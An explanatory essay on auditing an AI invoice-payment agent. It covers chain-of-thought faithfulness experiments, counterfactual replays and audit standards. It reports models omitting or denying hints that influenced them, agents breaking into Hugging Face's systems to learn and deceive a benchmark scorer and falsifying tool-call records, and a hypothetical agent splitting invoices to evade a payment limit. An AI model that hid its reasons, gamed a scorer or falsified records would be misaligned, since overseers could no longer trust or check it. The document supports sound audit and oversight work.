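Researchers often treat reasoning text as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chain of thought into a model or dataset also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

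### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

To measure omissions, researchers need a fact they know affected the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues compared similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, such as an answer attributed to an expert. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these features shifted the models' answers, but their reasoning did not mention the features.

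Later experiments follow much the same steps. In Zaman and Srivastava's version, the researchers:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
2. Pick one of the other options at random, say D.
3. Ask the question again, this time adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
4. Keep the case only if the model switches to D.
5. Check whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor.

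The fourth step matters because if the model still answers B, there is no sign that it used the hint, so there may be nothing to disclose. The disclosure rate is the share of cases where the model switches its answer and mentions the hint in its reasoning, out of all cases where it switches.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran the experiment on two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so an auditor can't assume that a long explanation is complete.

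Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or about 29% of those given with a hint. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. These disclosure rates are approximate, because when Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

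Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If invoice agents behave similarly, an agent might mention a suspicious instruction in an invoice but not a harmless-looking note that also affected its decision.

Some models deny an influence rather than just omitting it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models said they saw no hint in the question, although the hint had demonstrably affected their answers. Asking the agent directly whether it considered the supplier's country would therefore provide little evidence.

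What an auditor finds also depends on which text they search. A keyword search in Young's study found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognise. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning. Either way, a company that stores only the agent's closing summary loses much of the evidence.

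An agent's failure to mention a fact is weak evidence that the fact didn't affect its decision, unless the agent usually discloses the facts that do. Suppose an auditor initially thinks it equally likely that a fact did or did not affect a decision, and the agent never mentions facts that had no effect. If the agent discloses 25% of the facts that did have an effect, its silence lowers the probability of an effect only from 50% to 43%. If it discloses 89.9% of them, its silence lowers the probability to 9%.

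### When reasoning text is informative

An explanation can leave out a hint without being false, just as a clerk who writes "matches the order" on an invoice leaves out most of what he looked at without lying. Zaman and Srivastava argue that these experiments confuse omission with a false account. Many of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when the researchers let them generate more text.

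In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead suggested thinking of the reasoning text as a scratchpad. A model doesn't need to write down a fact it can use in a single forward pass, but if it needs several steps to work something out, those steps are likely to show up in the text.

METR tested this by giving models clues to the answers to mathematics questions they had failed in all ten attempts. Some clues stated the answer, and others required work, such as solving a riddle in an email and adding four. The questions had no answer options, because in a multiple-choice test a model can guess the hinted answer, and researchers may then wrongly conclude that it used the hint without saying so.

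A model passed METR's test if its reasoning either acknowledged the clue or showed all the major steps from the clue to the answer. If the clue was "7 + 8 × 2", a model that multiplied 8 by 2, added 7 and claimed to have seen the sum in a dream would pass, because it showed its working even though its story was false. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly did neither. The models often failed to mention simple clues.

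This suggests that some omissions from the invoice agent's reasoning are stronger evidence than others. The model could take a simple fact like "The bank details changed on September 11" into account without writing it down. Splitting a $16,000 invoice to get around the limit takes planning, because the agent has to choose two amounts and submit two requests. If the reasoning shows no trace of such a plan, that is some evidence that the agent didn't have one.

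METR also had a model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the solver had used one. The model caught 99.3% of the runs with clues and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without. Even at those rates, if an auditor checked 40,000 invoice decisions and 400 of them rested on an improper reason, the detector would catch about 397 of the 400 and wrongly flag about 1,500 others. Roughly one flag in five would be correct.

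The experiment used three models from 2025, and METR had to write an unusual prompt to make them use the clues reliably. Newer models may behave differently. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 3, 2026) that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer can detect less about its conduct from its reasoning text. Astra has more control over this text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI called the decrease "substantial" in the model's system card.

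OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection, so the results do not show that Astra conceals its reasons in ordinary work. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and it saw no sign of messages hidden in unrelated text. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. The news site Forkast attributes the less legible reasoning to a design called recurrent depth, but OpenAI does not mention this design in its overview, so the explanation needs confirmation.

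Disclosure rates vary so much that an auditor should measure the rate for the agent under audit, and again after each model update. For example, the auditor could copy 100 invoices that the agent held and add a note to each copy that the finance director considers payment urgent. Suppose the agent then pays 40 of them and mentions the note in 10 of those cases. The disclosure rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 41%. The agent may have changed some of those 40 decisions by chance, so the auditor should also re-run the 100 invoices without the note.

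### Changing one fact and running the agent again

A counterfactual replay does not depend on the agent's explanation. The auditor replays the stored case with simulated tools, changes one fact, and compares how often the agent makes each decision. For an invoice that the agent might hold, the effect of a fact is

effect = P(hold | fact present) − P(hold | fact absent)

Hu and colleagues define a party's causal contribution to a harm in the same way, as the probability of the harm with that party's decisions minus the probability without them. They call this quantity "a theoretical anchor" because nobody can observe it directly, and they suggest counterfactual replay as one way to approximate it.

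The auditor has to run both the original and the edited version many times. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which uses the method to find out why agents fail, keeps everything before a decision fixed, edits only what the model sees at that point, and draws the same number of samples from each version. *ReplayRCA* (2026) calls the unedited runs a paired placebo. Without them, the auditor would compare the edited runs with the single decision in the record, and could mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the edit.

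The table shows three invented cases, each with 20 runs of the original version and 20 of the edited version. The p-value, from Fisher's exact test, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the edit had no effect.

| Case | Edit | Holds, original | Holds, edited | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent held an invoice because the delivery record was missing | Add the delivery record | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Below 0.001 |
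| Agent paid $9,400 after a change of bank details | Remove the notice of the change | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1.0 |
| Agent paid a Portuguese supplier | Change the supplier's country to Latvia | 4 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0.048 |

In the first case, the agent said it held the invoice because the delivery record (or goods receipt) was missing. Adding the record cut the holds from 19 to 2, so the stated reason mattered a great deal. The auditor can't conclude it was the only reason, since the agent still held the invoice twice.

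The $9,400 payment gives the opposite result. Policy required a hold until someone had called the supplier, so an agent that followed it would have held the invoice in all 20 original runs. This agent held it in three of those runs, and in two of the runs without the notice, so the notice barely affected the decision. With so few runs, the notice could still have raised the hold rate by as much as 27 percentage points, but that is far less than the policy required.

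The agent had the notice but gave it almost no weight when it made the $9,400 payment. Its explanation was apparently accurate in leaving out the notice, so an auditor who worried only about unfaithful explanations would have missed the problem. Testing the agent's claim that the match and the limit moved its decision requires separate edits. For instance, the auditor could remove the delivery record and see whether the agent stops paying.

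In the third case, changing the supplier's country raised the holds from 4 to 11, although the agent's explanation did not mention the country. The country may be an unstated factor, or the increase may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 58 percentage points. The auditor may also have tried many other edits before finding this one. If 20 irrelevant facts each have a 5% chance of producing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

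A sensible next step is to repeat only the country edit, with 60 new runs of each version, and to report these runs separately from the earlier ones. If the proportions stayed the same, the agent would hold the original in 12 runs and the edited version in 33, and the p-value would be well below 0.001.

### Where the replay should start

If the auditor changes the country only at the final decision, after the agent has finished its searches, any difference in the decision comes from how the model weighed the information it already had. *Beyond Skill Evolution* favours this approach because a full re-run is expensive and later steps can diverge for unrelated reasons. But the country may also have affected which records the agent looked up. To test for that, the auditor has to change the country before the searches and let the agent continue from there.

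*Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned, replays everything from that step on, and attributes any later difference to the deleted document. That attribution is safe only if the model always gives the same output for the same input. For other models, the auditor needs repeated runs and a placebo. Deletion also shows only what happens if the agent never sees a document. It would not show how the agent would react to a different delivery quantity.

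In either kind of replay, the agent has to write new reasoning after the edit. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) shows why, using two small Qwen models and pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a log file was locked. When the researchers kept the reasoning text fixed and changed only the history, the models' decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs out of more than a hundred. If an auditor removed the bank-change notice but left September's reasoning in the context, the agent might follow the old reasoning, and the notice would seem irrelevant even if it had affected the original decision.

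The experiment is also evidence that reasoning text can drive an action, at least in small models. But when the researchers edited only the statements about the lock in a model's reasoning, the action changed in just one pair. An auditor therefore can't test a stated reason by deleting the sentence that contains it.

Replays measure how the agent tends to decide. They do not establish what it would have done on September 14 if that day's invoice had been different, because chance also affected that day's decision. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) presents a method for such questions. The method infers the likely hidden conditions of the run from what happened, then produces a set of outcomes that, with high probability, includes the one that would have occurred. In tests on the control of a wireless network, it did better than running the agent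 again. An auditor who wants to know whether a fact generally matters does not need this method.

### Linked facts and unrealistic edits

A company's records repeat the same fact in many places. If the auditor deletes the notice of September 11 but leaves the history of earlier payments to the old account, the agent can still work out that the account has changed, and the notice may look unimportant only because the edit was incomplete. To prevent this, the auditor has to make the account number the same throughout the supplier's history.

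The opposite problem could explain the result for the Latvian supplier. European account numbers begin with a country code. If the auditor changed the country to Latvia but left an account number starting with PT, Portugal's code, the agent may have held the invoice because of the mismatch, which would be good practice. A proper edit also changes the address, tax number, phone number and account number.

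When an edit changes this many details, any one of them could have caused the holds. The auditor can add a control edit that moves the supplier within Portugal, from Lisbon to Porto, with a new address, phone number and account. If the holds rise just as much, the country is probably not the reason.

Edits can also produce cases that would never occur, such as a delivery dated before the order, and the agent's reaction to these is poor evidence of how it treats ordinary files. The auditor can mix edited files with real ones and ask an experienced accounts clerk to pick out the edited ones. If the clerk can do so easily, the auditor should improve the edits before drawing any conclusion. Where real variations exist, they are better than edited files. One example is the same supplier's invoice from a month when the delivery record arrived on time.

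### When either of two reasons would be enough

Changing one fact at a time can also hide a reason that mattered. Suppose the supplier of the invoice without a delivery record had also charged 8% more than the order allowed. The auditor runs all four combinations 20 times each and counts the holds:

| | Price 8% too high | Price as ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery record missing | 20 | 19 |
| Delivery record present | 18 | 2 |

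When the invoice has both faults, the missing delivery record and the wrong price, the agent holds it 20 times. Correcting both lowers the holds to 2, but adding only the delivery record lowers them to 18, and correcting only the price lowers them to 19. Either of these single corrections, tested alone, would suggest that the fact hardly mattered. Each fault was enough for a hold, so the agent's explanation would have been reasonable if it had mentioned either.

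Each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. Five facts have 32 combinations, which would take 640 runs at 20 runs each. The auditor can limit the number of runs by testing only the facts in the stated reason, the facts the policy names, and a few that should not matter, such as the supplier's country. When a single edit has no effect, the auditor should check whether the file contains another good reason for the same decision before calling the stated reason false.

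### How METR inferred a motive from records

Investigators cannot always run a replay. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done and why. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so the investigators could not query it and had to infer the motive from records.

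METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another. To check the transcripts' coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action behind each one. They estimate that the transcripts include a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

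The agents might have wanted solutions to the benchmark's tasks, or to learn how its automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The investigators had a language model tag every motive that appeared in the reasoning of each of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%.

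The agents' conduct supported the same conclusion. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, which would have made searching for its solution pointless. Before the break-in, most of the work they coordinated on the message board was meant to get past the scorer. This is stronger evidence than the tags alone because it includes what the agents did as well as what they wrote.

METR says only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by wanting to understand the scorer. It notes that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart and that the investigators did not have time to inspect the tags carefully. They also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. Agents had falsified some of the recorded tool calls in roughly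 7% of the transcripts, though the falsifications the investigators found were only small-scale tests.

METR's 2025 argument gives some reason to trust the reasoning text here, since a break-in by hundreds of agents takes a lot of planning. But the investigators did not run an experiment to test the cause. The agents believed, wrongly according to METR, that the scorer would read their transcripts. If the model were available, researchers could replay the agents in a sealed simulation, correct this belief in half the runs, and see whether fewer agents joined the break-in in those runs. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and that this could take weeks or months.

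An auditor reporting on the $9,400 payment can separate the claims in the same way. The bank's record and the call register show that the agent paid without a call. The replays support the more cautious claim that the agent gave little weight to the change of bank details. If the vendor had already retired the model, the auditor could report only that the notice was in the agent's context but not mentioned in its reasoning.

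### The objection that people misreport their reasons too

When customers want to audit a single decision, Aampe, which sells agents for marketing messages, asks them, "How do you audit a single *human's* decision?" It argues that people can almost always explain why they acted, but that the explanation is almost certainly at least partly wrong. It recommends asking about patterns instead, such as why agents rarely send messages on a certain topic, because the answers suggest something to change.

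Aampe offers no evidence for its claim about people, and a vendor has an interest in customers not questioning individual decisions. The claim is plausible, but auditors already have to corroborate what employees tell them. When an explanation is unreliable, auditors have good reason to keep examining the decision and look for other evidence about it.

If an agent's model is fixed and its starting state can be restored, an auditor can have it decide on the same invoice 40 times, with and without one fact. This test wouldn't work on a clerk, because the auditor can't make the clerk forget the invoice. But a clerk's explanation is better in one respect, since the clerk may remember the invoice, whereas an agent that answers months later has only the record.

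Aampe is right that a single decision can be a poor guide to what needs fixing. If the agent pays a certain invoice in half of its replays, looking for the reason behind the one recorded payment may turn up nothing. But some people are entitled to an answer about a single decision, including those with a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. A supplier whose invoice has been on hold for two months will also want to know about that particular invoice.

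Auditors also need experiments to explain patterns across many decisions. Suppose the company's records show that the agent holds 12% of invoices from Latvian suppliers and 5% of those from Portuguese ones. The agent may treat the countries differently, or the Latvian suppliers may send more invoices with errors. To separate the two explanations, the auditor can take 200 invoices from Portuguese suppliers and run the agent on each one twice, once with the original invoice and once with the supplier's location changed to Latvia.

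Suppose 172 decisions stay the same, 24 change from pay to hold, and 4 change from hold to pay. If the country had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about twice in 10,000 tests. The auditor could report that moving a supplier to Latvia raises the rate of holds by about 10 percentage points. Whether that is a fault depends on the company's policy, which might call for extra checks on suppliers in countries where the company has little experience.

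## From exceptions to an audit conclusion

By now the auditor has graded samples of invoices, compared payments with records and run replays. Suppose the results for the invoice agent look like this:

| Test | Old version of the model | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all invoices | 2 deviations in 150 | 9 deviations in 150 |
| Invoices paid despite a discrepancy | 0 deviations in 59 | 5 deviations in 59 |
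| First payments after a change of bank details (all 40 checked) | 1 of 24 without a call-back | 6 of 16 without a call-back |
| Replays that test the stated reason | None, because the vendor had retired the model | Reason contradicted in 3 of 20 |

### Sorting the exceptions

An exception is any result that a sound process should not have produced. Exceptions include all deviations, gaps in the records, and explanations that a replay contradicts.

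| Exception | Example | Is the decision a deviation? | What the auditor does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rule | The agent splits a $16,000 invoice into two payments | Yes | Searches all 40,000 invoices for the same breach |
| Poor judgement | Two orders could match an invoice, and the agent picks one and pays | Yes, once the reviewers have settled the grade | Looks for what such cases have in common |
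| Missing record | The agent pays on a day when logging has failed | Unknown | Looks for other evidence and tests the record-keeping separately |
| Reason contradicted by replay | The agent says it held an invoice because of the price, but still holds it when the price is right | Not for that reason alone | Stops treating the agent's explanations as evidence |

Suppose four of the new version's nine deviations are broken rules: one split invoice and three payments at prices above the company's 2% tolerance. A program can search the whole year for both faults and count them exactly. The company can then enforce these rules in fixed software instead of relying on the agent to follow them.

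The other five are poor judgements. The reviewers disagreed about two of them, and a third reviewer settled the grades. Even if the auditor dropped both, the remaining seven deviations in 150 would give an upper bound of 8.6%, well above the tolerable rate of 5%. An auditor should run this check whenever a conclusion depends on disputed grades.

A missing record doesn't prove that the agent decided wrongly, because the logging software can fail while the agent works normally. Suppose that, of the 150 payments without a matching record, 110 were made on one day in November when the logging server was down, 30 turned up in a sub-agent's log and 10 remain unexplained. For those 110 payments, the auditor can check the orders, the delivery records and the supplier file. If these match the payments, the company probably owed the money. But the auditor still doesn't know whether the agent opened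 any of those documents before it paid.

One of the November payments is in the new version's random sample. Under AS 2315, auditors should ordinarily count a selected item as a deviation if they can't test it as planned or by another suitable method. This guards against a company improving its results by losing records. With that payment counted as a deviation, the sample has ten deviations, a rate of 6.7% with an upper bound of 11.0%.

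The ten unexplained payments need individual investigation, since someone may have deleted their records. If the gaps were so large that the auditor could not do the necessary work, the PCAOB's AS 2201 would require the auditor to decline to give an opinion or withdraw, rather than count the gaps as deviations.

When a replay contradicts the agent's stated reason, the decision may still be sound. In the three invoice cases here, the auditor removed the fact the agent had cited, checked that the file contained no other sufficient reason, and found that the agent still made the same decision. This finding matters most when someone relies on the explanation, such as an employee who approves a payment after reading only the agent's summary. It also matters if the replays suggest that the agent used a factor the company forbids.

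The $9,400 payment shows why these categories need to stay separate. The payment broke a rule, but the replays did not contradict the agent's explanation, because the fact the agent left out had barely affected the decision.

### How serious the failure is

AS 2201 grades deficiencies by severity. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of them, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement of the accounts will go uncorrected. A significant deficiency is less severe but still deserves the attention of those who oversee financial reporting. Anything less severe than that is classed as a deficiency.

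Severity depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be, not on whether one has occurred. The auditor doesn't have to express the likelihood as a percentage, although the invoice samples allow a rough calculation.

The agent will very likely miss more call-backs, since the new version skipped 6 of 16. But it can pay at most $10,000 at a time, so the 40 first payments after a change of bank details could not exceed $400,000 in total. Suppose a misstatement of $2 million would be material for this company. The missed call-backs would then probably not be a material weakness on their own, unless thieves could also collect many later payments. The auditor still has to consider the missed call-backs together with other deficiencies that affect the same account.

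The general failure rate is a larger problem. Suppose the new version made 12,480 payments averaging $2,500, or $31.2 million in total. If bad decisions were spread evenly over invoices of all sizes and each one misstated the accounts by the full payment, the upper bound of 11.0% would mean $3.4 million in errors. That estimate is too high, because a payment for 100 cartons when 96 arrived is mostly correct. If only half of the $3.4 million were wrong, the errors would total $1.7 million, just below the threshold.

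But under AS 2201 the auditor also has to consider the volume expected in future periods. The new version will handle all the invoices next year. If the volume stays the same, it would pay $78 million, and even the halved figure would rise to $4.3 million.

Another control could reduce the severity if it is precise enough to catch a material misstatement. Suppose the company compares its accounts with each supplier's statement every month and investigates differences above $50,000. That check would catch one large error, but it could miss 340 errors of $10,000 at different suppliers, which add up to $3.4 million. A $500 threshold might make the check precise enough, but with the $50,000 threshold the auditor would have good reason to call the failure a material weakness.

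A single material weakness at year-end requires an adverse opinion, which states that the company's internal control over financial reporting was not effective. The old version's good results don't change this, because the opinion applies to a single date. The company could have avoided an adverse opinion by fixing the problem early enough for the auditor to test the fix. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a legal team found through quarterly monitoring that a vendor's update had made a contract-reading tool less accurate, and restored the earlier version within 24 hours.

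An agent's opacity doesn't by itself determine the severity of a deficiency under AS 2201. An auditor can measure how often the agent pays wrongly without being able to read its model, and a fully transparent control can still fail too often. Some writers nonetheless see the opacity itself as the weakness. Alex Li, in a preprint on AI agents and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, raises the fair concern that a chief executive's certification of the accounts may mean less when important processes depend on decision logic that nobody can reconstruct.

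### Whether a control that fails at a known rate is effective

Suppose the company repaired the agent and a large sample showed a deviation rate of 2%, with little uncertainty. The agent would make about 800 bad decisions a year, and management would know it. Auditors could reasonably disagree about whether such a control is effective.

One view is that a control performed by an AI agent can be effective despite some exceptions, because the PCAOB tolerates some deviations and an auditor would probably accept the same rate from a department of clerks. Misreading a delivery record has the same effect on the accounts whether a person or a model does it.

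The opposing view starts from Lomidze's point that a language model deviates by design. A clerk who skips a step has departed from the procedure, but the agent's 2% failure rate is part of what the company chose to install. On this view, the auditor should treat that rate as a design question and ask whether the control would meet its objective even if it performed exactly as expected.

This is the better way to frame the question, but the answer isn't always no. If the 800 bad decisions are small pricing errors and a monthly check finds most of them, the process as a whole can meet its objective. The agent and the monthly check would then form one control, and the auditor would have to test both.

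A known failure rate is much harder to defend when the company could easily prevent the failures. Ordinary software can block every payment to a changed account until someone has logged a call. A company that relies on an agent to follow this rule, knowing that the agent sometimes ignores it, accepts a risk for little benefit.

### Tolerances, intervals and the opinion

COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may itself have to change. The separate tolerances that it expects organisations to adopt could cover accuracy, data leakage, bias, explainability and the pace of model changes. For the invoice agent, the company might have set these tolerances at the start of the year:

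| Measure | Tolerance | New version | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions, all invoices | Below 5%, with 95% confidence | Upper bound of 11.0% | No |
| Missed call-backs | None | 6 of 16 | No |
| Payments without a decision record | Below 0.1% | At least 110 of 12,480, or 0.9% | No |
| Needless escalations | Below 10%, with 95% confidence | 3 in a sample of 100, upper bound of 7.6% | Yes |
| Model updates during the year | At most two | One | Yes |

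A list of measures tells management more than a single verdict would. Here it shows that the agent pays too readily and that the company could accept more escalations. But a list also gives the company more ways to make a bad result look good, such as by reporting that the agent met two tolerances and "nearly met" a third. The company should therefore decide in advance which failures are decisive.

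Lomidze, who favours reporting rates with their uncertainty, also wants boards to state how much failure they will tolerate for each control. He worries that organisations will otherwise reduce the result to a green tick on a dashboard, which would hide the uncertainty from the people making decisions about risk. He concedes that risk committees have no established way to use an interval. Their members would ask what baseline makes a rate acceptable, how much loss the failures represent, and over what volume.

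An auditor can answer much of this by converting the deviation rate into a number of decisions. Nine deviations in a sample of 150 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 11%. At 40,000 invoices a year, that is about 1,100 to 4,400 bad decisions. The natural baseline is the error rate of the clerks who did the work before, but many companies will never have measured it.

The case for keeping a pass-or-fail opinion is also strong. Under AS 2201, the auditor gives an opinion on the company's internal control as a whole, not on each individual control. A shareholder who learned that one agent fails between 3% and 11% of the time couldn't tell whether the accounts were reliable, because that depends on the amounts involved and on which errors the other controls catch. The auditor, unlike the shareholder, has examined both. An opinion, unlike a table of intervals, also obliges the auditor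 to commit to an answer.

A pass/fail conclusion doesn't show how close the result was. Two agents with upper bounds of 4.9% and 5.1% may differ by one disputed grade, but only the first meets a 5% tolerance.

The two forms of reporting can coexist because they have different readers. The auditor must already tell management and the audit committee in writing about every material weakness, and can include the rates and bounds in that communication. Shareholders would still get the opinion. The IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* describes a survey, part of the consultation on audit evidence, in which investors, analysts and lenders can say whether they want something different.

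### What the draft ISA 330 would change

The same consultation covers ISA 330, the international standard on how auditors respond to the risks they have identified. The existing *ISA 330* requires evidence of how a company applied a control at relevant times in the period, how consistently, and by whom or by what means. The more an auditor relies on a control, the more persuasive the evidence must be. An auditor of the invoice agent could cite the consistency requirement as grounds for testing each version of the model.

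The draft would change when auditors can rely on tests of controls alone. Auditors usually combine these tests with substantive procedures, which look for errors in the accounts themselves, for example by asking suppliers what the company owes them. The existing standard requires substantive procedures for every material type of transaction, whatever the risk. According to the AUASB, the draft would remove that blanket requirement. Auditors could test only the controls for a particular risk if the risk is neither significant nor, before controls are considered, near the top of the scale, and if the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level.

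The invoice agent would probably not qualify. Payments to changed bank accounts carry an obvious risk of fraud, and a control with an upper bound of 11.0% has not reduced that risk enough. The fixed rule that blocks payments above $10,000 is a better candidate. An auditor who relied on controls alone would have to justify that decision, and the XRB expects such judgements to need more documentation.

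The draft also clarifies that indirect controls, which include IT general controls, can fail without changing the conclusion about the controls they support. Suppose the company's process for approving model changes missed the vendor's update. An auditor who had sampled each version directly could still reach a conclusion about the agent's decisions, but one who had relied on testing a single decision could not.

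Three paragraphs of the draft's explanatory material (A59, A62 and A63) address how emerging technologies might affect the consistency of automated controls, and the IAASB asks respondents whether they support these paragraphs. This is the right problem to address, but explanatory material helps auditors apply requirements and does not add new ones. Auditors should therefore expect to keep choosing their own tolerable rates, sample sizes and numbers of replays.

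### Whether human approval is a real review

Companies often respond to such findings by pointing out that an employee approves the difficult cases. Suppose the invoice agent escalates 5,000 invoices a year with a recommendation for each, and employees approve all but ten.

Employees who review an AI agent's recommendations are at risk of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on AI output. An employee who has approved hundreds of sound recommendations has learned that checking rarely finds anything, and the bad ones may look much like the good ones. The degree of over-reliance varies between companies, so the auditor should measure it instead of assuming that employees do or don't check carefully.

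The approval system logs how long each review took. If the median is eight seconds for invoices with three supporting documents, most approvals can't have involved much reading. A long review time is weaker evidence that the employee did read the documents, since they may have left the window open while doing something else.

The document system's log shows whether the employee opened the order and the delivery record. This is better evidence than time alone, but an employee can open a file without reading it. The log is most useful when it shows that the employee never opened the delivery record, because they then could not have compared it with the invoice.

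If employees rejected only ten of the agent's 5,000 recommendations in a year, either the recommendations are nearly always right or the employees approve whatever they see. To find out which, the auditor can have independent reviewers grade a sample of the recommendations. If the reviewers find that 6 in 100 were wrong, about 300 of the year's recommendations were wrong, and the employees caught at most ten of them.

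The auditor can test the employees' review directly by planting errors. With management's agreement, the auditor adds 30 faulty recommendations to the queue, such as paying an invoice for more cartons than arrived, and makes sure the software blocks any of these payments that an employee approves. If the employees reject only 3 of the 30, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that they catch fewer than 24% of errors of this kind; if they reject 27, the auditor can conclude with the same confidence that they catch more than 76%. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real mistakes, because employees who catch an invoice for a million dollars may still miss one that charges for four missing cartons. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not when.

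The company can also make real review more likely. COSO suggests keeping AI assistance apart from the authoritative decision in important areas. For example, an employee could record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. Replacing the employee with a second agent is a weaker safeguard if both agents use the same model. KPMG warns that a single flaw in a shared model can affect every agent that uses it, whereas people in a team bring different perspectives.

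### What a vendor's report covers

The other usual safeguard is a report from the vendor's auditor, but KPMG warns that a standard SOC 1 report may miss agent-specific risks. The vendor's auditor tests controls against a list of control objectives. These might require that only authorised staff can change the software and that the system processes every invoice once. The vendor could meet both objectives while the agent pays suppliers without a call-back, because no objective covers the quality of the agent's decisions.

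If the report includes AI agents under objectives for the whole accounting system, the company has to work out whether the tests covered the agent at all. The vendor may also rent its model from another firm, and KPMG advises obtaining reports on such subcontractors if they are significant.

Many reports also assume that customers perform certain controls themselves, called complementary user entity controls. KPMG expects managing AI risks to depend increasingly on people performing such controls. If the vendor's report assumes that the customer's employees check the agent's recommendations, but those employees approve 27 of 30 planted errors, the report gives the customer little assurance.

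Under AS 2201, auditors should also compare the period that the vendor's auditor tested with the date of their own conclusion, and ask about changes in between. If the vendor's report covers the 12 months to June 30 and the vendor updated the model in August, every test in the report predates the version running at year-end. The company's auditor could then ask for further work by the vendor's auditor, visit the vendor, or test the company's own checks on the agent's output.

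Vendors may also offer an AI certification. KPMG considers these certifications useful for assessing a vendor's governance, but says they generally don't address the points in a process where errors could enter the accounts.

### Two ways to word the finding

An auditor in a hurry might write this:

> The invoice agent operated effectively during the year. The auditor tested 458 invoices, and the agent complied with policy on the great majority. Its logs show why it made each payment. Employees reviewed all escalated invoices, and the vendor's SOC 1 report covers the agent. The auditor noted no significant deficiencies.

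The first sentence combines two versions of the model whose results were very different. The figure of 458 adds samples of risky invoices to random samples, so no single rate describes it. The logs record the agent's stated reasons but not what produced its decisions. "Reviewed" means only that employees clicked a button. The last sentence would be unacceptable even if the results had been good. Under AS 2201, auditors should not report that they noted no deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, because the audit is not designed to find all of them.

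A finding that stays within the evidence is longer:

> The auditor tested the invoice agent's decisions from January 1 to December 31 against the attached standard, which the auditor had fixed before seeing the results. The vendor replaced the model in August, so the auditor drew a random sample of 150 invoices for each version. The old version's sample contained 2 deviations (1.3%). With 95% confidence, its deviation rate was below 4.1%, within the tolerable rate of 5%. The new version's sample contained 10 deviations (6.7%), including one payment that the auditor could not fully test because its record was missing. The upper bound on its deviation rate is 11.0%, above the tolerable rate, so the evidence does not support reliance on its decisions. The auditor also checked all 40 first payments after a change of bank details. The agent made seven of them without the required call-back, six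 after the model was replaced. Employees who approve the agent's recommendations rejected 3 of 30 planted errors, and nobody investigates differences below $50,000 in the monthly comparison with suppliers' statements. Neither check is precise enough to compensate for the agent's failures, which the auditor considers a material weakness at December 31. The auditor did not establish why the agent made each decision. The auditor replayed 20 of the new version's decisions, and in three the stated reason had no detectable effect. The auditor could not replay the old version's decisions, because the vendor had retired it. The company has no decision record for 120 payments. A logging failure explains 110 of the missing records, but the auditor does not know whether the agent checked the documents before making those payments. The other ten missing records remain unexplained, and the auditor does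 not know whether those payments were proper. These results do not apply to any later version of the model.
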